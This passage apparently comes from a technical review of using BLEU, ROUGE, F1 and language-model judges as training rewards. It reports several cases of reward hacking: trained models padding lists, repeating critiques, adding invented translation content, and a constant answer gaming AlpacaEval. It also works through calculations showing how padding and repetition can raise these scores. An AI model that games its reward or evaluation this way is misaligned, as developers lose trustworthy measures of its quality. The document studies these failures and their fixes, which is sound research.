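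Both figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The second reader preferred the reward model's answer outright 47.5 per cent of the time, so unless that reader had very few ties, BLEU lost more often than it won. The readers were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't set up the comparison and didn't know which model had written which answer. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference). The test was large enough to rule out a collapse into gibberish, but too small to show that the two models were equally good.

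Chang and colleagues measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and searches the web for support. Its main score combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a recall measure that rises with the number of supported claims up to a set limit.

| Questions | Supervised, one pass | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 (57.2) | 60.7 (56.0) | 60.5 (63.9) |
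| LongFact | 81.6 (82.6) | 87.0 (81.6) | 89.0 (84.9) |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 (48.4) | 50.5 (45.0) | 54.2 (49.4) |

BLEU had the highest precision, shown in brackets, on all three sets. On FreshQA, it also matched the reward model's overall score with answers about half as long. This result is plausible because a reference contains specific names and numbers, and a model gets a higher BLEU score for reproducing them.

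However, VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave Kane Tanaka's name and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023. VeriScore found no support for that claim, but it gave credit for the statement that she had lived through the Great Depression. A model could raise this score by adding true but useless sentences.

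### A less favourable retest in 2026

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BLEU as one of several alternatives to their own reward. They trained on 10,000 prompts with reference answers generated by GPT-4o-mini, and averaged each result over three runs. The table shows averages across five chat benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, chat version |
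|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Supervised | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO with reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

BLEU again did much better than random rewards, but it did worse than both supervised training and the reward model on all three models. It also made the Llama chat model slightly worse. One of the five benchmarks, IFEval, uses a program instead of a language-model judge to check whether answers obey instructions such as length limits. Llama's IFEval score fell from 76.8 to 69.2 after training with BLEU, but only to 76.0 with the reward model, so a biased judge can't fully explain BLEU's weaker results.

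Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they picked their prompts at random, although Chang and colleagues had found that BLEU needs hard prompts. The retest may therefore understate how well BLEU works. But Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided models already trained for chat, and the Llama result suggests that BLEU does little to improve such a model.

The winning method in the retest also scores answers with little compute during training. Beforehand, a language model picks out the keywords in each reference, about 15 per cent of its words, and writes short programs to check features such as length and formatting. The reward depends on whether the keywords appear in the right order and on how many checks the answer passes. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the presence of keywords regardless of order, the average for the smaller Qwen model fell from 31.1 to 17.8 and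 its answers grew excessively long. The choice of keywords also matters. Keywords chosen by tf-idf led to an average of 27.4, little better than the 27.0 from keywords chosen at random.

### What the speed is worth

Chang and colleagues report that SacreBLEU, a fast version of BLEU, can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model (0.8 milliseconds versus 39.3). In training, they used a slower version of BLEU that takes 4.8 milliseconds, about an eighth of the reward model's time.

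Replacing a reward model with BLEU shortens training only slightly, because scoring answers takes far less time than generating them and training the model on them. Jiang and colleagues measured 131.6 seconds per full training step with a reward model and 122.4 with BLEU, a reduction of 7 per cent.

BLEU also removes the need to collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, or keep a second large model in memory, but it does need references. The main experiment took them from an existing dataset. Chang and colleagues also had four commercial models write new references for the 50,000 prompts, for $352 in total, of which $237 went to Claude. That is cheap, but BLEU's scores then depend on answers from much larger models.

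### Why training did not collapse into word matching

BLEU's formula explains part of the result. Suppose an answer of c words shares a fixed number of n-grams with a reference of r words, and the model pads it with words that match nothing. Each precision is then proportional to 1/c, so

```
BLEU ∝ (1/c) × e^(1 − r/c)    while c ≤ r
BLEU ∝ 1/c                    once c > r
```

Padding an answer with gibberish raises its BLEU score until the answer is as long as the reference, then lowers it. If an answer is half as long as the reference, doubling its length with gibberish raises the score by 36 per cent, because losing the brevity penalty outweighs the halving of the n-gram precisions. Doubling the length again halves the score. Pure recall, by contrast, rewards padding without limit.

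Long references also rule out the trick that worked on video captions, where the stock answer "A man is playing" was about as long as the captions it had to match. Against a 200-word reference, the brevity penalty would multiply the score of a ten-word stock reply by e^(−19), which is practically zero. A generic 200-word reply would escape the penalty, but to score well it would have to match runs of up to four words in references on thousands of different subjects.

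References can be too long, however. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model with Gemini's references, its average score was 34.6, barely above where it started. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so it couldn't reach the length that BLEU rewarded. References from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B led to an average of 41.9, almost as good as the 42.4 with Claude's. Across five reference models, BLEU's agreement as a grader correlated only weakly (0.34) with its success as a reward.

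BLEU's success as a reward probably owes much to the starting model. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already writes, and a capable model rarely produces gibberish that happens to score well. A base model also seems to need little guidance to become a passable assistant. When Jiang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model only on mathematics problems, with a reward for the right final answer, its chat average rose from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on chat prompts with BLEU as the reward brought it to 23.8.

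Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, saw the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Training on mathematics alone raised its win rate on the first version of ArenaHard from 26.5 to 64.2 per cent. Training with a reward model on chat prompts brought it to 79.4 per cent, and they conclude that rewards which only check a final answer can't make up the difference. They didn't test BLEU, which scores the whole answer and might have produced a result between the two. Still, if training on mathematics alone can improve chat results this much, BLEU's gains on base models are weaker evidence of its quality than they seem.

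Chang and colleagues attribute their success, after earlier attempts to train on BLEU had failed, to better starting models, references and training methods. They tested different references and starting models, but they didn't train without the brevity penalty or with a recall score alone, so the explanation above of the formula's role is still an inference. Short training may also have helped, since the models went through 5,000 prompts only once. The 512-token limit would also have stopped responses from growing indefinitely.

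The models did develop one empty habit. After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!", a word found in fewer than 1 per cent of the references. Chang and colleagues doubt that the model was gaming BLEU, because the word earned no matches and the version trained with the reward model began with "Sure!" even more often. They suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from Qwen's original training. One extra word barely lowers the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward did little to remove the habit.

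The paper reports no test of padded or constant answers, either with BLEU as a grader or on the trained models. For all three starting models, training with BLEU produced more repetition than training with the reward model. On the larger Qwen model, the average share of repeated phrases was 15.5 per cent against 13.2, a small difference. Measuring how much reward an empty answer could get would require searching for the single generic reply that scores best across all 5,000 prompts, as other researchers did for captions, and comparing its BLEU with the trained model's.

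## Models trained on similarity scores that learned to pad and repeat

The chat models trained on BLEU picked up no habit much more serious than opening responses with "Certainly!". Other models, also rewarded for output that resembled a reference text, learned to pile up arguments, repeat themselves or list every emotion that might apply. Their rewards rose as they did this, and the developers noticed only when they looked at the outputs or at a different measure.

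### A summariser trained on ROUGE

Researchers used overlap scores as rewards well before chat models existed. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles. Such networks normally learn by predicting each next word of a human summary, which penalises a good summary that puts the facts in a different order. ROUGE penalises reordering somewhat less, so Paulus and colleagues tried it as a reward.

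For each article, their program wrote two summaries. It built one by always taking the most probable next word, and the other by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training then reduced this quantity:

```
ROUGE loss = (ROUGE of the most-probable summary − ROUGE of the random one)
             × log(probability of the random one)
```

If the random summary scores higher than the most probable one, the bracket is negative, so making the random summary more likely lowers the loss. The most probable summary is the baseline, much like the group average in GRPO.

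Paulus and colleagues warned that training of this kind can raise ROUGE without making summaries more readable or relevant. Their remedy was to keep some of the ordinary training:

```
mixed loss = γ × ROUGE loss + (1 − γ) × next-word loss
```

The next-word part favours natural prose, because it depends on how probable the network finds each word of a human summary.

| Articles | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
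|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | Next word | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| | ROUGE | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| | Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |
| New York Times | Next word | 44.26 | 27.43 | 40.41 |
| | ROUGE | 47.22 | 30.51 | 43.27 |
| | Both | 47.03 | 30.72 | 43.10 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on both collections. The combined training scored slightly higher on ROUGE-2, where Mu and Lim's broken summaries also fell behind, but the gaps here are too small to be more than a hint. The paper's abstract reports the ROUGE-only model's score of 41.16, but its claim of more readable summaries refers to the combined training. Choosing between the two models by ROUGE-1 would have meant picking the one its developers had reason to distrust.

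Paulus and colleagues also stopped the summariser from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary, since human summaries almost never do. They applied this rule only when the trained model generated summaries, so it didn't change which summaries earned a high reward during training. It may have hidden some repetition that training on ROUGE had encouraged.

### How little the early runs changed

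Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that such training taught a model much. They trained a translation system on German and English text with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. The entropy of its next-word probabilities, which is high when probability is spread over many words, changed more clearly. It fell from 3.45 to 2.82, so the model had mostly become more confident in its word predictions.

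This can happen even if the reward carries no information. Suppose a model gives its top word a probability of 0.7 and another word 0.3, and every choice earns a reward of 1. The model picks the top word 70% of the time, and each time the update raises that word's internal score by 0.3 units. It picks the other word 30% of the time, and each time the top word's score drops by 0.7 units. The changes cancel out on average, but most single steps strengthen the top word. In simulations with a constant reward, Choshen and colleagues found that an update was far more likely to raise the top word's probability than to lower it. In another simulation, the right word earned the highest reward, but after 100,000 steps it became the model's top choice only if it had started in second place.

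They also reported that a constant reward could improve BLEU about as much as a BLEU reward did. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this. Its translation models got worse with a constant reward of 1, and when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value, the average gain was only 0.09 BLEU. They concluded that a meaningful reward does matter, which seems the better-supported view for their task of adapting a translator to a different kind of text.

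On either view, a training run that changes BLEU by less than half a point gives the model little chance to find text that exploits the reward's flaws, so the absence of such text is weak evidence that BLEU is a safe reward. Current language models can already write long lists and restate a point, and developers can train them for much longer.

### Critiques that multiplied

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two chatbot answers by writing a critique and then picking the better answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the pick is correct, and a random guess is correct half the time. When they tested existing models, 20 to 30 per cent of correct picks came with a flawed critique.

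They therefore added a reward for writing a critique similar to a human's critique of the same two answers. A language model does the matching, so this isn't a cheap scorer. It lists the arguments in both critiques and counts those that agree in meaning and in which answer they favour. The last step, however, computes recall, precision and F1 as ROUGE does, with arguments in place of words. For F1, this comes to:

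```
F1 = 2 × matched arguments / arguments in both critiques together
```

Wang and colleagues first used recall as the reward. The model learned to produce too many critiques, which raised its reward while its benchmark results got worse. A more accurate matcher wouldn't have prevented this, because if a human gives two reasons and the model gives twenty that include those two, recall is still 1. Jiang and colleagues' reward for keywords in any order was also a form of recall, and it too produced overlong answers.

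Recall had looked like the best measure when tested against human labels, but that test used a fixed set of critiques, so it couldn't show what a model would write when rewarded for recall. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or flawed and counted how often each measure agreed with their labels. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matcher and all arguments counted, recall agreed on 46 critiques and F1 on 42. With only the decisive arguments counted, both agreed on 45.

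The researchers switched to F1 on the decisive arguments, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the matcher. A correct pick earned 1 point, plus a bonus if F1 was above 0.5, and a wrong pick earned nothing. The cut-off still left some room for padding. If the human critique has two arguments, a critique with both of them and three irrelevant ones has an F1 of about 0.57 and gets the full bonus. A fourth irrelevant argument lowers F1 to exactly 0.5, which is too low for the bonus.

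### How precision, recall and F1 treat extra text

Suppose the human critique has three arguments, and a model can offer four of its own, with chances of 90, 60, 30 and 20 per cent of matching one of them. If it adds them in that order, the expected scores are:

| Arguments offered | Expected matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
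| 3 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Precision is highest when the model makes its safest point and stops, which is why BLEU needs a brevity penalty. Recall rises with every addition, however unlikely. F1 comes out in between, and the formula shows where the balance lies. With h matches among T arguments in both critiques together, F1 is 2h/T. A further argument with a probability p of matching changes it on average to

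```
2(h + p) / (T + 1)
```

which is higher than 2h/T only if p is above h/T, or half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.60, an extra guess pays if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of matching. At an F1 of 0.20, anything above 10 per cent pays. F1 therefore stops unlimited padding but still rewards many guesses that are probably wrong, especially from a weak model.

Repetition is a separate problem, because its effect depends on how the scorer counts copies. Take a critique with one right argument and two wrong ones, against a human critique with three. Its F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. The model then states the right argument three more times:

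| Treatment of the copies | F1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| All copies count as one argument | 0.33 |
| Each copy adds to the length, but only one counts as a match | 0.22 |
| Each copy counts as a match in precision, but not in recall | 0.44 |
| Each copy counts as a match in both | 0.89 |

The second row is the clipping that BLEU uses, and it is the only one of the four that penalizes repetition. BERTScore resembles the third row because any number of a text's words can match the same reference word, so repeating a good match can raise the text's precision.

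### Critiques that repeated

After Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and trained for longer, the model began repeating the same critique. Its responses became far too long, and the reward for critiques rose suspiciously while the reward for correct picks fell. Having two separate rewards helped, since a single total could have hidden the decline.

Their published prompt tells the matcher to count only unique arguments, as in the top row of the table. If that instruction was there from the start, F1 alone can't explain why repetition raised the reward, and GPT-5 mini may have miscounted. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques. For the rest, a neural network trained on the similarity-based rewards estimated the reward, and it might also have given credit for repeated points.

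To fix this, the researchers had the matcher check for repetition first. A critique that makes the same point several times scores 0 on precision, recall and F1. This is much harsher than clipping, and a sound critique could lose its bonus because it restates its main reason at the end.

The finished method improved the grader. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the seven benchmark scores in the paper average 63.4 per cent with the critique reward and 61.6 without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, which doesn't match its seven scores.) The researchers then used each version as the grader to train a chat model. The model trained with the improved grader wrote shorter answers, and four language-model judges preferred its answers in 52 per cent of comparisons and the other model's in 39 per cent.

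### Long lists of emotion words

In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model is given a short video of a person and names the person's emotions without a fixed list of labels. The score is the F1 between the model's list and the labels people gave the same video. Since "happy" and "joyful" should count as the same answer, the scorer merges different forms of a word, then synonyms, and then maps each word to a broad category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related feelings. It removes duplicates, computes F1, and averages the result over five wheels.

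Suppose the true labels are "happy", "surprised" and "nervous", and a model answers "happy", "surprised" and "angry". If these four emotions belong to different categories, precision and recall are both two-thirds, so F1 is 0.67. Adding "joyful", "cheerful", "delighted", "amazed", "astonished" and "startled" triples the list without changing the score, as long as each word falls in a category the answer already includes. If one of them falls in a new category on some emotion wheel, it might match another label.

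A wheel with few categories is also easy to cover completely. On a wheel with six, a list naming one emotion from each category would have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67 for this video, the same score as the short answer. A model could produce this list without using the video.

Lian and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, using this score as the reward. When they ran the trained model, it produced long lists of redundant emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read. They attribute this to the scorer, which ignores synonyms and gives each extra word another chance to match.

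### Three length penalties

To fix this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model's list was longer than the true one, and they tried three formulas for the penalty. In the table, t is the number of true labels and n is the number of predicted ones. The penalties shown are for 3 true labels and 9 predicted, and the last two columns give scores on 532 test videos.

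| Penalty | For t = 3, n = 9 | Overlong lists | Score, one run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | yes | 68.39 | |
| log t / log n | 1/2 | no | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| t / n | 1/3 | no | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| 1 / (n − t + 1) | 1/7 | no | 67.60 | 67.74 |

With any of these penalties, a nine-word list can score at most 0.50 for a video with three labels, even if its F1 is perfect. A three-word list with two correct words scores 0.67, so padding no longer helps. The penalties work on lists like the one above because they count the words before the scorer merges synonyms.

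All three penalties eliminated the overlong lists and lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.8 points in single runs. The standard deviation over three runs was between 0.10 and 0.33, so the smallest of these losses is close to noise. The model had scored 62.52 before reinforcement learning, and ordinary supervised training on the same data raised that only to 62.84. Since the score hardly fell when the long lists disappeared, most of the gain from reinforcement learning can't have come from padding.

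However, these scores use the same measure as the reward, and the padded model scored highest on it, so a team that looked only at the score would have kept that model.

The strictest penalty also caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, and they recommend the other two. A small calculation suggests why. If the model adds the missing "nervous" to its three-word answer, three of its four words are right and F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.86. The strictest formula then cuts the reward to 0.43, t/n cuts it to 0.64, and the logarithm cuts it to 0.68. Only the logarithm keeps the reward above the original 0.67, so the other two give the model no incentive to add even a word that is certain to be correct.

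The logarithmic formula, which Lian and colleagues describe as the most lenient of the three, becomes the harshest when a video has only one true label. In that case log t is 0, so any answer with two or more words earns nothing.

The penalties didn't remove every side effect. On four tests that require only classifying a speaker's feelings as positive or negative, the trained model scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points lower than before. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to its tendency to name more specific emotions when a simple label would do.

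An earlier version of the work, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested a similarity reward with no outside reference. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward compared the emotion words in the reasoning with those in the answer. Two identical lists of emotion words get full marks even if both are wrong. Training on this reward alone lowered the model's score from 62.52 to 57.55.

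### Similarity scores as a safeguard

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to translate colloquial subtitles between Chinese and English for the video site Bilibili. Their reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from a weaker model's with 99.5 per cent accuracy. During training, though, the translator began to add content that wasn't in the original, and the reward model gave these translations high scores. Their length stayed normal, so a length penalty wouldn't have prevented this. The researchers found the problem by comparing the rewards with GPT-4o's ratings, which didn't show the same steady improvement, and they used BLEU as part of the fix.

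Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model in each round on the translator's latest output. That alone was unstable, so they also had the reward model predict each translation's BLEU, which they say steadied the training. Predicting BLEU should help against invented material, because words that match nothing in the reference lower BLEU's precision. They didn't use BLEU directly because references can contain errors and show only one way to phrase a sentence. Since their reward model estimates BLEU without a reference during training, a translator might still learn to raise the estimate without translating better.

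Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, use embeddings to penalize a model for skipping its reasoning. The model is supposed to reason before answering multiple-choice medical questions, but such models sometimes just state the answer where the reasoning should be. The scoring program compares an embedding of the reasoning with embeddings of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest cosine passes a threshold, the program subtracts a penalty proportional to that cosine from the reward. They report less gaming and good accuracy with their full set of penalties. But if the embedding averages over all the words, as sentence-t5's does, a model could bring the cosine below the threshold by surrounding the stock phrase with filler.

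## Language-model judges compared with cheap scorers

Filler and repetition can raise a similarity score because the scoring program doesn't check what information a text contains. A language-model judge, which is a large language model prompted to rate a text or choose the better of two, can partly check this. It avoids the crudest failures, but it has biases that a writer or a training run can exploit.

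Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested language-model judges on 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the better answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its final result stayed the same. For example, one rewrite uses unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx to reach the correct price of a magazine. The judge should switch to the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early judge, switched in 62 per cent of cases, and five models from 2026 switched in 89 to 97 per cent. Such obvious nonsense is easier to spot than fluent but empty writing, so the result doesn't settle how judges treat the latter.

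### Length and the AlpacaEval correction

Early judges tended to rate longer answers higher. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark for chat models, has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline answer and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The figures are percentages:

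| Model | Measure | Concise | No request | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Win rate | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt could nearly triple GPT-4 Turbo's win rate.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It comes from a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

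```
P(win) = logistic( model + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction )
logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect.

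After fitting the regression, the program sets the length term to zero, keeps the model and instruction terms, and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, which makes the length term 0.76. The predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59 per cent. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent.

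Dubois and colleagues compared both measures with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models by human votes. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although with so few models the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It also moved one version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, up 20 places.

If a model writes more when it has more to say, and those answers win on merit, the regression still attributes some of their success to length through φ, and the correction removes it. A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent and the length-controlled rate was 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per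 cent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing only the requested length could still move a model's length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent.

Factors other than length can also influence a judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (ICLR 2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported that a constant answer unrelated to the questions reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. A judge that sees one question at a time cannot detect that a model has given the same answer to all 805. A program that measures word overlap between a model's answers to different questions would detect this immediately.

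### Padding, formatting and tone in newer judges

The preference for length has weakened or reversed in many newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with relevant but redundant phrases and counted how many verdicts changed. The table shows changes per 100 verdicts, minus those that also occurred when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The last column shows the effect of rewriting either answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

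| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 | 35 |

With the 2026 judges, padding rarely helped a worse answer, but a better answer often no longer won once it was padded. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias because the padded answer was still supposed to be the better one. A bias against padding is at least safer than a bias toward it. Tone is more troubling, since rewriting answers in a different tone changed about a third of the verdicts. Some of those changed verdicts could be reasonable, though, because the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

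Formatting had a large effect on slightly older judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and other markdown formatting. Other pairs contained an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other answer. For example, a judge that chose the formatted answer 80 per cent of the time and the plain one 4 per cent of the time, and called the rest ties, would score +0.76.

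| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 per cent of the time. The sample is small, but the judges seem to favour formatting more than readers do. A bag-of-words scorer that ignores punctuation would give both versions about the same score, so this surface feature affects it less than it affects the language-model judges.

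The effect of length also depends on the task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found correlations of at most 0.15 between answer length and the judge's score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller specialised models, but the extra length didn't raise their scores.

### Training against a judge

A judge's preferences matter more when its scores are used as the training reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write short stories under two rewards. Under the first, a judge scored each story on its own against a fixed rubric, a list of criteria such as plot and character. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories stopped improving early. Some stories also contained stray symbols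 mid-sentence.

The second reward was the share of pairwise comparisons a story won. For each prompt the model wrote eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared every pair on one criterion at a time. Training began with a single criterion and added another every 100 steps, up to 13, with half the weight always on the newest.

| Model | N-gram repetition | Win rate against the untrained model |
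|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.51 | |
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Comparisons, growing rubric | 7.52 | 73.9% |

These win rates come from a language model's judgements. Three professional annotators also compared stories from the untrained model with stories from the second training method. They preferred the second method's stories 70.5 per cent of the time, so the drop in repetition came with better stories.

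Comparisons probably help because they still rank the stories when absolute scores cluster near the top. Comparisons with a fixed rubric reached a win rate of 69.6 per cent, while absolute scores with the growing rubric reached 55.7 per cent. On health questions, though, the growing rubric accounted for most of the gain. The criteria there are easier to check, so absolute scores may already be fairly reliable.

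A model can still game a judge that compares stories, since a judge biased toward a certain trick will prefer the story that uses it. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, so they add a new criterion at that point. A simple n-gram count also detected the rise in repetition under the fixed rubric. This is a good use for a cheap scorer that isn't itself the reward.

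### Scorers trained for one task

Between word counting and a general-purpose judge are neural networks trained to predict human ratings for one kind of text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tested one of these, CometKiwi, on pairs of translations that people had rated. CometKiwi dates from 2022, has 550 million parameters, and needs the original sentence but no reference translation. The table shows how often each scorer picked the translation that people had rated higher, on the harder pairs:

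| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese and about as well as the larger Aya model on translations into German. On translations from Chinese into English, it trailed both large models by at least 17 points. These results support using a small specialised scorer for some language pairs, but not all.

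In Gehrmann's other test, scorers judged whether an article supports the claims in its summary. On 7,793 summaries in several languages, a model trained on ratings from the same collection had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, while none of the large judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. The trained model was a version of mT5-XXL, which has about 13 billion parameters, so it was specialised but not small. It had also learned any quirks in the kind of ratings the test used. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human raters, so the judges may have applied a consistent standard that differed from the raters'.

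Both winners are trained neural networks, which take more computing power than counting words and need many human ratings for each task. Their success shows that a larger judge isn't always more accurate. But neither test included text written to fool them, so the results are little evidence of how well they resist gaming.

### What a thousand judgments cost

Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, most of which are language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models read both answers, so they don't count as cheap scorers here, but they are much cheaper than ordinary judges. At the median, the 2026 judges cost 37 times as much as these models and took six times as long.

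| Option | Cost per 1,000 | Reference needed | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU or ROUGE | well under 1 cent (estimate) | yes | expected words without an answer |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 2–3 cents (estimate) | no | long answers, unfamiliar text |
| Typed decision model | 2–20 cents | no | order of answers, tone |
| Language-model judge, 2026 | $0.31–$7.28 | no | tone, invented citations |
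| Human reader | about $1,000 (estimate) | no | fatigue, errors outside their expertise |

The prices for decision models and judges come from Lukassen and colleagues and are for comparing two fairly short answers. The first two estimates are based on the scoring times from the BLEU experiments and an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour for a graphics processor. The last is based on the assumption that a reader spends three minutes on each answer and earns $20 an hour.

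The price of references narrows the cost gap. Chang and colleagues paid an average of $1.76 per thousand references, which adds 22 cents per thousand answers if each reference serves eight answers, as in their training. Ranking eight answers by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 3.5 per answer. At the median price of 4 cents per thousand comparisons, a decision model would cost 14 cents per thousand answers, less than BLEU with newly bought references. The median judge, at $1.50 per thousand comparisons, would cost $5.25 per thousand answers.

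Scoring eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts costs about $6 with the decision model and $210 with the judge. BLEU is still far cheaper when references already exist or when a developer reuses them many times. But for a project of this size, price alone is no longer a strong reason to avoid a model-based scorer.

### A cheap filter with random checks

Another way to save money is to have a cheap scorer decide most texts and a judge decide only some. Usually, the scorer accepts texts above one threshold and rejects those below another, and the judge decides the rest. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes such a system for filtering documents, in which the costly model first labels a small sample that is used to set the thresholds. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) warns that thresholds set on small samples can miss the intended accuracy.

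*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined a decision model with a language-model judge and matched the best judge in its comparison on seven sets of texts, at 5.6 to 46.8 per cent of the cost. In another comparison, the combination trailed the best single judge by 1.4 to 3 points. A layered system in *PoQ-Judge* (2026) saved 72 per cent of the cost when it relied almost entirely on its cheapest layer, but its scores then correlated only at about 0.51 with true quality. That was enough to catch clearly broken output but not to grade good answers.

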